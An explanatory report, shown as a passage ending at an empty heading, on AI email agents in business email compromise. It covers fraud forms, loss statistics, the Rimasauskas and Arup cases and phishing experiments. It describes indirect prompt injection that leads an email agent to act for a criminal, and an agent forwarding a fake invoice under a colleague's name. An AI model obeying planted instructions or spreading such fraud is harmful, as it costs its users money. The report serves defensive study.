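# AI agents as vectors and victims in business email compromise and social engineering

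## Business email compromise and the agents now working in mailboxes

Business email compromise (BEC) is a fraud in which a criminal impersonates a trusted business contact, usually by email, to redirect money or obtain data. It is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving someone into acting against their own interest, without breaking a technical barrier. According to the FBI's 2022 public notice *Business Email Compromise*, the fraud targets businesses and individuals who handle legitimate requests to transfer funds. It works largely because paying people is the victim's job, and the criminal asks for one more payment of a familiar kind. In the FBI's ranking of internet crimes for 2025, BEC came second by reported loss, at $3 billion, behind investment fraud.

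AI agents now read and answer mail in many of the mailboxes where business email compromise takes place. A criminal may be able to mislead an agent through the mail it reads, or may use the agent's position inside a company to impersonate the person it works for.

BEC takes four common forms. In the first, a criminal spoofs a chief executive, finance director or company lawyer, making a message look as if that person wrote it, and asks for an urgent or confidential transfer. Trend Micro's *Security 101* calls this "CEO fraud" and adds that the request sometimes goes straight to the bank. In the second, the criminal breaks into a real employee's mailbox and writes from it. In the third, the criminal sends a false invoice in the name of a company that the victim buys from. In the fourth, the criminal tells the victim that a known payee has changed bank accounts. Security Affairs recounts that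 in 2015 the FBI was already describing the invoice version as the "Supplier Swindle", based on complaints going back to 2009.

One fraud can fit several of these forms, because "spoofed" and "compromised" describe where a message came from, while the invoice and the bank account describe what it requested. FCSAmerica's *Business Email Compromise* gives an example in which the criminal takes over a supplier's real mailbox and alters the payment details on a bill that the customer was expecting. The criminal does not always want a bank transfer. The FBI notice also covers requests for employees' personal data and tax forms. An older FBI guidance page, *Business email compromise*, describes a chief executive asking an assistant for the serial numbers of gift cards, and a homebuyer receiving instructions for wiring a down payment.

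### One invoice, from request to payment

In a hypothetical case, the furniture maker Alder & Finch buys its oak from a sawmill it trusts, Korpela Timber, and expects a bill for $38,400 at the end of the month. A criminal has gained control of a mailbox at the sawmill. The bill arrives on time and for the right amount of oak, with a note that Korpela has changed banks.

The accounts clerk at Alder & Finch accepts that the sawmill sent the message because it came from the correct address, but someone else was using the sawmill's account. The clerk then checks the bill against the purchase order, finds that they match, and correctly concludes that Alder & Finch owes $38,400 for oak.

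Then the clerk replaces the supplier's old bank details with the new ones. The fraud depends on this step, because the account number is the only false detail in the bill. The FBI advises businesses to confirm such changes through a secondary channel. In what security staff call call-back verification, the clerk confirms the request using contact details the company already had on file, such as a phone number from an old contract. Emailing the sawmill would not help, because the criminal is reading its mail.

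The finance manager approves the month's payments. The manager sees a familiar supplier, an expected sum and a colleague's sign-off, and so relies on the clerk's check. The bank receives a properly authorised instruction from its customer and carries it out. The sawmill, still waiting for its money, assumes that a good customer is paying late. This delay gives the criminal time for the cash-out, which moves the money beyond recovery, often through accounts held by recruited third parties known as money mules.

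Small companies are especially exposed at the third of these steps, the change of bank details. Criminals often target them because they tend to approve payments and change account details based on trust and email, with no independent check, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, as reported in Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*.

### What an email agent can do

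*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), defines AI agents as software systems that perceive context, reason over goals and take actions. Some run from end to end with no active user, while others act for a user "whose identity and intent are carried into the workflow". Here, an email agent means an AI system that reads a user's mail and can also act, for example by sending, forwarding, filing or starting a payment.

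To work in a person's mailbox, an AI agent needs workspace credentials, which are the sign-in rights or access tokens that let it use that person's mail, files, calendar and business software. Its access depends on that person's permissions. Asböck (2026) reports in *Users can now access shared and delegated mailboxes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that Microsoft's Copilot can now work in any shared or delegated mailbox that its user already has permission to open. A shared mailbox is one that several people use, such as a company's address for invoices. A delegated mailbox is one that its owner lets someone else manage, as executives often do with their assistants. Copilot gains no access that the user lacked, and the company's existing controls stay in place, but an executive's assistant may have permission to open a great deal.

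Agents also change how soon a message is acted on. Some people set up an agent to acknowledge, sort or discard messages, and Robb (2025), in *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents*, points out that it can do so as soon as a message arrives, before its user has seen it. At Alder & Finch, software might therefore read the sawmill's bill before any person does.

The consequences depend on what the software is allowed to do. If it can only summarise, its mistakes take effect only when a person acts on them. A summary that describes the bill as routine and leaves out the new bank details could mislead the clerk, but the clerk still has to change the supplier's record. An agent that can send or forward email puts its mistakes into other people's inboxes under its user's name. An agent that can update records or start payments may take over the decision the fraud depends on. Dynamic Business concludes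 that an assistant able to draft a payment is a more valuable target than one that only summarises, and advises companies to limit what their tools may act on.

On a call with investors in July 2026, Microsoft (2026) said Copilot was evolving from chat, to completing multi-step tasks, to autonomous agents that run for long periods. It also said it was opening more than 650,000 actions in its business software to agents, in finance and supply chain among other areas, under the same permissions and audit trails as for any other user. The rules for such agents are still being drafted. NIST, the US standards body, collected public comments in February and March 2026 on its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which ties the benefits of agents to understanding their security properties and controlling what they can reach.

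Nobody seems to publish a count of email agents. The closest substitute is probably Microsoft's count of paid Copilot seats, which are licences for individual employees to use the assistant in Microsoft 365. Microsoft reported over 30 million seats in July. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company's products, that was up from 20 million a quarter earlier and represented roughly 7% of Microsoft 365's commercial customers. A seat gives an employee an assistant that can work with mail, but the employee may not let it act, and the figure excludes all rival products. Microsoft gave no newer user count in October, but it said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and that automated tasks had nearly doubled since July (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

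Surveys cover more organisations but give only a rough idea of how many use email agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures include agents of every sort, most often in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The share looks lower still among American businesses at large. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used any AI at all from December 2025 to early May 2026. If that is right, at most one US business in five had an email agent in the spring, and the true share was likely well below that. Large companies are clearly ahead in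 adopting agents, and many of the small businesses that BEC hurts have no agent for an attacker to mislead.

### Four ways an agent enters the fraud

News coverage tends to call all of this "AI-powered phishing", which hides differences that matter for prevention. The table separates four cases by whom the criminal deceives and whose authority the criminal uses.

| Case | What happens | Whom the criminal deceives | Whose authority the criminal uses |
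|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal's own AI | A criminal's AI system writes the lure | The person who receives it | Nobody's; the criminal only pretends to have it |
| Misled agent | Incoming content leads an email agent to do what the criminal wants | The agent, and often a person who relies on it | That of the agent's user |
| Agent in a captured account | A criminal inside a real user's account puts the agent there to work | Colleagues and business contacts of the user | That of the account's real owner |
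| False agent | Someone grants workspace credentials to an agent that a criminal controls | The person who approves the access | That of the person who approved it |

Criminals can use AI to defraud a company that uses none itself. SecureWorld's *FBI*, an article on the bureau's 2025 figures, describes attackers using text generators to quickly produce emails in the tone and vocabulary of a particular company's leadership. The generators reduce the work of spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to one recipient or a small group.

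A misled agent can go wrong in two ways. It may believe something false, as the clerk did, and handle a bill with a new account number as a normal bill. Or it may fall for indirect prompt injection, which is text placed in content that an AI system will read so that the system treats the text as an instruction. The security company Barracuda reported emails of this kind in October 2026, some of them about supplier payments. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines an injection by a mismatch of authority among three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source can decide what its own content says, as a sawmill does when it states what it is owed, but it has no authority to redefine the user's task by giving the agent instructions.

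The difference matters because a perfect defence against injection would stop an agent from following instructions planted in emails, but the agent could still accept false information in them, such as a fake bill.

A criminal who takes over a real user's account can also use the agent in it. The criminal does not have to deceive the agent, because it follows the instructions of whoever is signed in. Companies faced account takeover well before they had agents. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) explains that business accounts are worth more to a thief than private ones because they often give access to sensitive company data and supply an identity that the thief can use against other employees. Phishing sent from a genuine account inside the victim's own organisation is called lateral phishing. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing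 at Scale* (2019) uses the term more broadly, for phishing from any compromised but legitimate account, so its findings also cover messages sent from one company to another. In one example from that study, the attacker replied to recipients who asked whether the email was genuine. An agent in the compromised account could do some of that work.

With a false agent, by contrast, an employee or administrator supplies the workspace credentials by approving what looks like a useful assistant. The criminal steals no password, and the victim keeps the account. Everything the agent does afterwards uses access that someone did grant, though they would have refused had they known who was behind the software. The approver is deceived once, at the moment of approval, but the agent's messages may then deceive colleagues.

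An agent can be both a victim and a vector in the same fraud. Suppose the purchasing manager at Alder & Finch uses an email agent. The altered bill reaches the manager's mailbox, and the agent takes it for a genuine invoice and forwards it to the clerk, who pays it. The agent is a victim because the criminal misled it, and a vector because it then carried the fraud to the clerk under a trusted colleague's name.

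The case still belongs only in the table's row for misled agents, because the criminal never entered the purchasing manager's account or gave the agent orders through it, and reached the agent only through the content of a message. "Victim" and "vector" are roles, and one agent can play both within a minute. From the clerk's side, though, the forwarded bill looks much like lateral phishing, because it comes from a colleague's real account. A clerk who would have questioned a supplier's new bank details may not question them when a colleague seems to have passed them on. Such handovers from software to people are likely to be common. In the Census data analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), 66% of firms said that they used AI solely to augment tasks.

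The agent is less clearly a victim if the manager had told it to forward every invoice to accounts, because then it made no judgment and did exactly what its user asked. An ordinary mail rule would have produced the same loss. It would be odd to call that rule a victim, but it is still a vector because it puts the manager's name on the criminal's bill. So an agent counts as misled only if it accepted something false or followed an instruction that did not come from its user. Applying that test after a fraud requires a record of what the agent read and what its user had told it to do. The clerk, who may not know that an agent was involved, would probably report only a false invoice.

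## What fraud reports and court cases show about losses

Companies in the United States that pay a false invoice can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 BEC complaints for 2025, with reported losses of $3,046,598,558. The mean reported loss was about $123,000 per complaint, roughly three times the bill at Alder & Finch.

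| Year | BEC complaints | Reported loss | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

BEC complaints rose by 16% in 2025 and reported losses by 10%, so the average loss per complaint fell for the second year running. Reported losses from all internet crime rose by 26% over the same year. The slower growth in BEC losses is weak evidence that cheap AI writing has not transformed BEC. It is weak because criminals use AI for other crimes too, and because better defences could have offset an increase in attacks.

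The mean is also a poor guide to what a typical victim loses. The 73 BEC complainants under 20 reported an average loss of about $207,000, compared with about $37,000 for those in their twenties. Teenagers are unlikely to be in charge of larger payments than their older colleagues, so one or two very large losses probably explain the difference. Very large losses must also raise the national average, though less visibly.

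The FBI's definition of BEC now extends beyond email to phone numbers and virtual meeting applications, so a fraud carried out by video call can count. But the FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, so if a criminal breaks into a mailbox, steals personal data and redirects a payment, the whole loss may be recorded under another type.

### How much of the loss involved AI

The 2025 edition was the first in the report's 25-year history to count AI-related complaints separately, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The FBI counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the losses and BEC for $30,256,592, in 135 complaints. Those 135 complaints made up about 0.5% of all BEC complaints and about 1% of all reported BEC losses.

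Those 135 complainants lost about $224,000 on average, nearly twice the figure for BEC as a whole. The difference is weak evidence that AI makes the fraud more lucrative, because a couple of large thefts could account for the high average in so small a group. Companies that lose a lot are also more likely to investigate, and so to discover that the criminal used AI.

The FBI attaches the AI label to any complaint in which the information reported refers to AI, so the label depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. A clerk can seldom tell whether a person or a program wrote a request to update bank details. A fake voice or face is more likely to seem odd in hindsight, so the label probably catches voice and video impersonation better than written lures. The FBI itself thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved. The label can also cover fraud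 committed without AI, such as a bogus AI company whose sales pitch was written entirely by a person.

The crime types in the FBI's table of AI-related complaints add up to only 13,496 complaints, which leaves nearly 8,900 complaints and about $95 million outside any listed type. Some of that money may have been lost to BEC. Even if all of it was, the AI-related share of BEC losses would be about 4%. The more serious uncertainty is about frauds in which AI was used but nobody noticed or mentioned it, which can't be estimated from the complaints.

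The FBI's complaint data do not track email agents. The FBI sorts complaints into 26 crime types and adds three optional labels, for AI, cryptocurrency and crimes against children, but no type or label is specific to agents. A complaint that mentioned an agent would be grouped under AI with those about cloned voices and machine-written emails, and one that did not would count as ordinary BEC. The FBI's totals are therefore consistent with agents having played no part in BEC in 2025, or a part that victims did not recognise.

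### Losses that victims do not report

Reporting to IC3 is mostly voluntary, and a company may prefer to settle the matter quietly with its bank or insurer. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, over seven times what victims reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

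Applying that ratio to BEC would imply a true loss of more than $21 billion, but there is little reason to trust that figure. The Federation's estimates for cryptocurrency crime and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the FBI's figures, so it seems to have used the same multiplier for every type of crime. A company that has lost $123,000 has more reason to file a complaint than a shopper who has lost $60, and the FBI may be able to help it freeze the money. The multiplier for BEC is therefore probably lower than seven, but any specific number would be a guess.

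Official figures from outside the United States can be even less specific. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that Hong Kong police recorded 32,142 frauds in the first nine months of 2025, up 0.1% from a year earlier, with losses of HK$5.64 billion (about US$725 million). These figures cover fraud of every kind, including shopping and job scams, so they can't supply a total for BEC. The largest case accounted for HK$145 million, or 2.6% of the losses. In that case, criminals used a deepfake (AI-generated video or audio imitating a real person) to pose as someone the victim knew and redirect transfers of virtual assets.

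Losses in a separate police series, for technology crime, rose 18% to HK$3.6 billion in the first seven months of 2025, even though the number of cases fell. Kong's article *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses* links the increase to criminals who use AI to identify high-value targets. That may explain it, but so could a few exceptionally large thefts. In hacking cases, losses rose more than elevenfold while the number of cases fell, which looks more like the effect of a few huge incidents than of a general change in method.

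### Money that the FBI freezes

A reported loss is not always final. IC3's Recovery Asset Team asks banks to freeze stolen money before criminals can move it on, a process the FBI calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. In 2025 the team acted in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million, or 58% of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal. About $507 million of the frozen money was in domestic cases and $172 million in international ones.

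These figures cover all types of fraud. BEC used to make up most of the team's incidents, but in 2025 the FBI saw a rise in tech-support fraud and account takeover, and it gives no overall freezing rate for BEC alone. The 58% also covers only the cases that the team took on. Even if all 3,900 had been BEC, they would be fewer than one in six of the year's BEC complaints. The frozen money comes to about 3% of the $20.9 billion that victims of all internet crime reported losing, and banks still have to return it to its owners.

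Recovering stolen money can depend on whether another victim has already reported the account it went to. In March 2025 an elderly homebuyer in Missouri received an email with instructions to wire over $1.3 million. It seemed to come from a title company, the firm that handles the paperwork in a property sale. After the victim complained, the FBI's team got the receiving bank to freeze the money. In April a city government in Oregon reported losing over $6 million, as much as the losses in 49 average BEC complaints, and the FBI found that the payment had gone to the same account. Because the receiving bank already knew about the account, it asked the city's bank whether the instructions were genuine, and the city's bank issued a recall.

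Whom victims notify also matters. In August 2025, homebuyers wired over $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their lawyers. They told their own bank and the lawyers tried to reach the receiving bank, but neither effort worked. When the FBI's team asked for a freeze, the full amount was still in the account.

### Attempts are not losses

Technology companies that filter email count the messages criminals send, which far outnumber fraud reports. Between August 3 and 5, 2026, Microsoft detected a campaign of more than a million emails, 87.7% of them sent to users in the United States. The criminal posed as the chief executives of many companies and asked their accounts departments to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000, supposedly for business software.

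The $50 billion sought in a million requests for $50,000 is not a meaningful estimate of harm, because filters stop some messages, several may reach the same company, and most recipients presumably do not pay. It is over 16 times what victims reported losing to BEC in all of 2025. Microsoft gave no figure for money lost. It found signs in the emails' underlying code that the criminal had used generative AI to develop the template, but it could not establish how much of the campaign AI had written.

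Criminals can also reach this scale with ordinary automation. On June 1, 2026, one campaign reached more than 67,000 users at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours, almost all of them in the United States. Microsoft attributes the speed to scripts that filled in names and sent the messages automatically. Some of the emails asked for a list of customers with unpaid bills, and others asked to change the bank account that received an executive's salary. The request for a customer list shows another weakness of loss data. A company that handed over its list might lose nothing itself but make its customers easier to defraud. Any loss would then appear in a customer's complaint, with no sign that the fraud began with the company's list.

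Microsoft counted nearly 9 million BEC attempts in April 2026, 3.4 million in May and 3.9 million in June. The April figure was more than double that of any earlier month, but Microsoft attributed it to a few large campaigns rather than a lasting escalation. The FBI received about 2,000 BEC complaints a month in 2025. Together, the counts suggest well over a thousand detected attempts for every complaint, though this ratio is rough because they cover different years and populations. Losses need not come close to doubling when attempts double.

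The mix of attempts is an equally unreliable guide to what victims lose money on. Between 87% and 92% of first messages in the quarter made no specific request and were only meant to start a conversation. Explicit requests to pay an invoice made up less than 0.4% of attempts in June, or fewer than 16,000. In August, attackers sent over a million fake invoices in three days, though someone who had read only the earlier figures might have concluded that invoice fraud was dying out.

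### The invoices that Google and Facebook paid

The best-documented large case predates today's AI tools. Between about 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas tricked two American internet companies into wiring over $120 million to bank accounts he controlled, according to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, a December 2019 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The prosecutors did not name the companies, but *Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam* (Roberts, 2017) identified them, and both confirmed it. CyberScoop reports that Facebook wired $99 million and Google $23 million.

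Both companies regularly bought hardware from Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Rimasauskas registered a company of the same name in Latvia and opened accounts for it there and in Cyprus. Employees of the two companies then received emails that appeared to come from Quanta's staff, with instructions to send their payments to those accounts. The companies did owe Quanta money for goods they had ordered, and they were used to paying it millions of dollars at a time.

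Employees therefore released the money by making the same decision as the clerk at Alder & Finch. They accepted new bank details for a supplier they knew. Call-back verification might have exposed the change, and it would have cost little compared with payments of this size. Convincing paperwork persuaded both the employees and the banks. To get past the banks, Rimasauskas used forged invoices, contracts and letters that appeared to be signed by the victims' own executives.

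The victims seem to have recovered most of the money. Entrepreneur reported in 2017 that Facebook said it had recovered "the bulk of the funds" soon afterwards and Google said it had recouped its money, though neither gave an amount. The court later sentenced Rimasauskas to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay about $26.5 million in restitution. The amounts collected may differ. If the restitution matches what the companies were still missing, they had already recovered over three quarters of their losses. A small company would probably fare much worse, because few victims have the resources to pursue money across half a dozen countries.

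### The video call at Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The message concerned a secret transaction, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. After the call, the employee put the suspicions aside and transferred HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million (Fortune, 2024).

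The employee released the money in 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, and the call seems to have changed the employee's mind. Seeing the finance chief's face must have felt like a check on the message, but the criminals had supplied both the message and the call, so the call could not confirm the message. The fraud came to light after the employee contacted headquarters, Dezeen reports. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time police heard of it on January 29, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

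The evidence in the Arup case consists mainly of statements by the police and the company, so it is thinner than in the Rimasauskas case, which ended in a guilty plea. Police had made no arrests by early February 2024. Later that year, Hong Kong's security chief told legislators that there had been three deepfake video frauds since 2023 and that police had solved one. The solved case, a scheme to obtain HK$200,000 in loans, was unrelated to Arup, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*.

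Neither Arup nor the police appear to have said how much of the money, if any, was recovered. In its results for the 2023–24 financial year, Arup (2024) put the fraud and its associated costs at £25.4 million. The stolen money was worth about £20 million, so if Arup had recovered none of it by then, the associated costs were roughly £5 million. Building magazine reports that Arup described the incident as resolved in the next year's accounts and recorded no further exceptional cost. That could mean that an insurer had paid, or only that Arup had closed its inquiry.

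Thefts of this size are rare, but a single one can distort loss statistics. One more complaint as large as Arup's would have raised the AI-related share of BEC losses reported to the FBI in 2025 from 1% to 1.8%.

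## How well AI-written phishing works on people

The finance employee at Arup sent the money after AI-generated faces seemed to confirm a message. Researchers can't take people's money to measure how often such deception works, so most send fake phishing emails and count how many recipients click a link. These experiments are the best available evidence on whether AI makes deceptive emails more effective, but someone who clicks would still have to take several more steps before making a payment.

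### From a convincing email to a payment

A phishing study can measure whether people find a message convincing, say they would click its link, actually click it, enter a password on the page that opens, or send money. The rates for these outcomes can differ severalfold.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a large university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails. Where an email led to a page asking for sign-in details, employees entered them 3.0% of the time.

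The ratio between clicks and stolen passwords is not stable, so researchers cannot estimate one from the other. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested 9,129 employees of another university. Half of the people who clicked on an email that seemed to come from their supervisor went on to enter data, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on a job offer from a colleague they did not know. Some people probably opened the job offer out of curiosity and grew suspicious when they saw the form.

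People's predictions of their own behaviour are also a poor guide. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge simulated phishing emails. The participants knew that every email was fake, yet in 37% of their answers they said they would open the link. That is about three times the click rate among employees of the two universities. Choosing to open a link in a survey has no consequences, and the survey did not let participants choose to ignore a message, which is probably the most common response to a real one.

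These measures are even less useful for predicting payment, because business email compromise often involves no link. The clerk at Alder & Finch only had to change an account number. People might pay less often than they click, since a payment takes more effort and usually needs a second person's approval, or more often, if they were expecting the bill. So a click rate of 10% does not set an upper limit on the share of companies that would pay.

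A phishing study's click rate depends on whether researchers count people or emails. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, found that 12 of 108 older volunteers (11%) clicked on at least one AI-written email, but the volunteers clicked on fewer than 5% of the 268 emails they received.

### AI against human writers

The best-known figures come from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Of those who received a generic spam message, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that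 a person checked and sometimes edited.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the AI performed on par with the experts. But each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%, and the AI could have been much better or much worse than the experts. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some may never have seen their email.

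The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be chance, but it does not measure the effect of AI, because the generic message differed from the others in its wording, its offer and how well it suited the recipients. The experts reached 54% with a single email offering research positions, sent to a whole group of participants recruited on and around university campuses. A relevant offer seems to have been enough to reach that rate, even without a separate email for each person.

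AI did much worse than human experts in an earlier test. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* reports that 37% of recipients clicked on emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4, 74% on emails that people wrote using an expert method, and 62% on emails that combined the two. Heiding and colleagues treat the rise in AI's rate from 37% to 54% in the later test as a sign that AI had improved. It surely had, but the rate for human experts fell by 20 points between the two tests, presumably not because they had become worse at writing. Differences in the participants and the messages could therefore explain much of the change.

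*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates as the 2024 study because it is the journal version of that study, not a second experiment. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies, cites an industry claim that AI-enabled phishing operations reach click rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. Those numbers match the experiment so closely that they probably come from it. If so, a result from 101 volunteers in four small groups is being cited as a fact about real criminal operations.

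Bethany and colleagues used a far larger sample. They simulated lateral phishing by sending university employees emails that seemed to come from inside the university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote one email for each of three situations, and the researchers adjusted the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject and urgency. Each employee received one of the six emails.

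| Apparent sender and subject | Clicked: human-written | Clicked: AI-written | Entered data: human-written | Entered data: AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| University address, about a campus event | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Unknown colleague, with a job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Overall, 12.2% of recipients clicked on the AI-written emails and 10.9% on the human-written ones. Nearly all of that difference came from the email about the campus event. Each writer produced only one email on that subject, so the difference may reflect the quality of those two emails. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could already write phishing emails as well as a professional writer, though it may not match someone who writes them for a living.

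The supposed sender and the subject mattered much more than who wrote the email. Employees were over four times as likely to click on the supervisor's email as on the job offer, whoever wrote it. Employees' jobs seem to have made less difference. Among finance staff, who are closest to the payments that BEC targets, 26 of 202 clicked and 11 entered data, about the average for the university. IT and security staff did no better, with 27 of 201 clicking.

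### What personal details add

The GPT-4 emails in that experiment were templates, so its results don't cover emails that AI writes separately for each person. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested such emails on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of the university's phishing training. It appears to be the newest and largest field experiment on the subject.

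Czybik and colleagues found public information about roughly half of the employees by searching the web for their email addresses. AI used that information to write personalised emails to 3,310 of them, and 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person. The researchers conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate.

That comparison probably overstates the effect. Most of the generic emails went to employees with no public profile, who may click less on any email, perhaps because more of them had left or rarely read their mail. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public profiles. About 7% of those sent the AI-written version clicked, and 5% of those sent the human-written one. Among people with public profiles, personalisation therefore multiplied the click rate by roughly 1.5 to 2. This range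 is rough because each generic version went to only about 300 of them.

More information about a person did not make the emails more effective. Among employees with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on the personalised email, barely more than the 5% to 6% who clicked on the generic ones. Among the other employees with profiles, about 12% clicked on the personalised email. Czybik and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the AI making less direct use of the facts when it had more of them. It is also possible that people who are easy to find online receive more unsolicited mail and have learned to ignore it.

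Human-written emails still clearly outperformed the AI's in this experiment. A senior security researcher spent up to seven minutes on each of 100 personalised emails, and 24 of the 99 recipients whose email arrived (24%) clicked on it. With so few recipients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10%.

This seems to contradict the parity that Heiding and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, while Czybik and colleagues wrote their personalised emails with small open models that ran on a single graphics processor. All the experiments on AI-written messages described here used models from 2025 or earlier. Today's models are much more capable, so the human lead has probably shrunk or disappeared, but nobody seems to have published a field experiment with a 2026 model.

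Conditions at the university also affected the rates. It had told employees that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete anything suspicious, which probably made them more careful. It also exempted the emails from its spam filter, although the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 when the researchers tried it. Employees of small companies may be easier to deceive. Czybik and colleagues cite a study by Weinz and others with 36,699 recipients. In some organisations, particularly smaller ones, over 30% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails.

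A field experiment can show that personal emails draw more clicks, but it reveals little about which details make the difference. Francia and colleagues studied that question in their survey. Participants supplied facts about their work, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used them to write emails at four levels of detail. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker and a shared project.

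Across 1,436 ratings, each added level raised convincingness by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale and the odds of a participant saying they would click by 28%. The share who said they would click rose less than the odds did, from 32% at the lowest level to 43% at the highest. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest, so it is unclear whether a name and job title alone have any effect.

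The participants' comments help explain why the gains were modest. Of 329 comments on how well an email fitted the person's work, a third were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One email mentioned lesson plans to someone who does not write them. Of the 62 comments on the use of email as the channel, 58 were negative, some from people who would have expected such a request in a chat program or by phone.

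More personal detail also made participants who said they would not click less likely to say they would report the email. The share who would report it fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, and more said they would just delete it. If people behave the same way at work, a company would receive fewer warnings about its most carefully targeted attacks. Reports are already scarce. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees reported 5.6% of the simulated phishing emails, less than half the share they clicked on.

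### What mailbox access could add

The information used in these experiments came from public web pages in one study, from the participants in another, and from the university's staff directory in a third. None of the experiments gave an AI system access to a mailbox. A criminal who has taken over an account, or an email agent working in it, could see who works with whom, which projects are under way and which bills are due.

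The most obvious advantage of reading real correspondence is accuracy, because a criminal has less need to guess at details. Wrong details made the survey's participants suspicious. The survey's most detailed emails come closest to this situation because they drew on a real coworker and a real project. Participants said they would click 47% of the time when an email from an individual mentioned the coworker, compared with 31% for emails from a department. But every email that mentioned the coworker was also written at the highest level of detail, so the name may explain only part of the difference. No email in the survey posed as the coworker, as a criminal using the coworker's captured account could.

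A genuine address should also help, though perhaps less than one would expect. Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 employees who had entered data, and 34 completed it. They agreed strongly that the internal address had influenced their decision to trust the email, averaging 4.8 out of 5. But the job offer also came from an internal address, and under 5% of its recipients clicked, hardly more than the roughly 4% who clicked on the generic emails from outside TU Braunschweig. Comparing two universities like this is crude, but it suggests that a trusted address works mainly when the request suits the apparent sender.

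Attackers can also learn from correspondence when a request would seem natural. Some questionnaire respondents had discussed professional development with their supervisor on the same day the fake email about it arrived. This was a coincidence in the experiment, but a criminal with access to the supervisor's mailbox might have known about the discussion, just as the criminal in the sawmill's mailbox could see when Alder & Finch expected its bill.

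The university had already seen a real attack of this kind, in which criminals used lateral phishing to collect sign-in details so they could divert payments to an overseas account. The attack affected seven accounts, and Bethany and colleagues report that dealing with it took over 2,000 hours of staff time, at an estimated cost of $73,500. The case confirms that criminals see captured mailboxes as a route to payments. It doesn't measure how much an internal address helps them, because it can't show how many people would have believed the same messages from an outside address.

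An experiment could compare how employees respond to the same request sent from inside and outside their company, with and without details from real correspondence. But the researchers would need access to private mail and would have to deceive employees by posing as people the employees know. Francia and colleagues chose a survey partly to avoid sending highly personalised deceptive messages to real workplaces.

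### Why payment goes unmeasured

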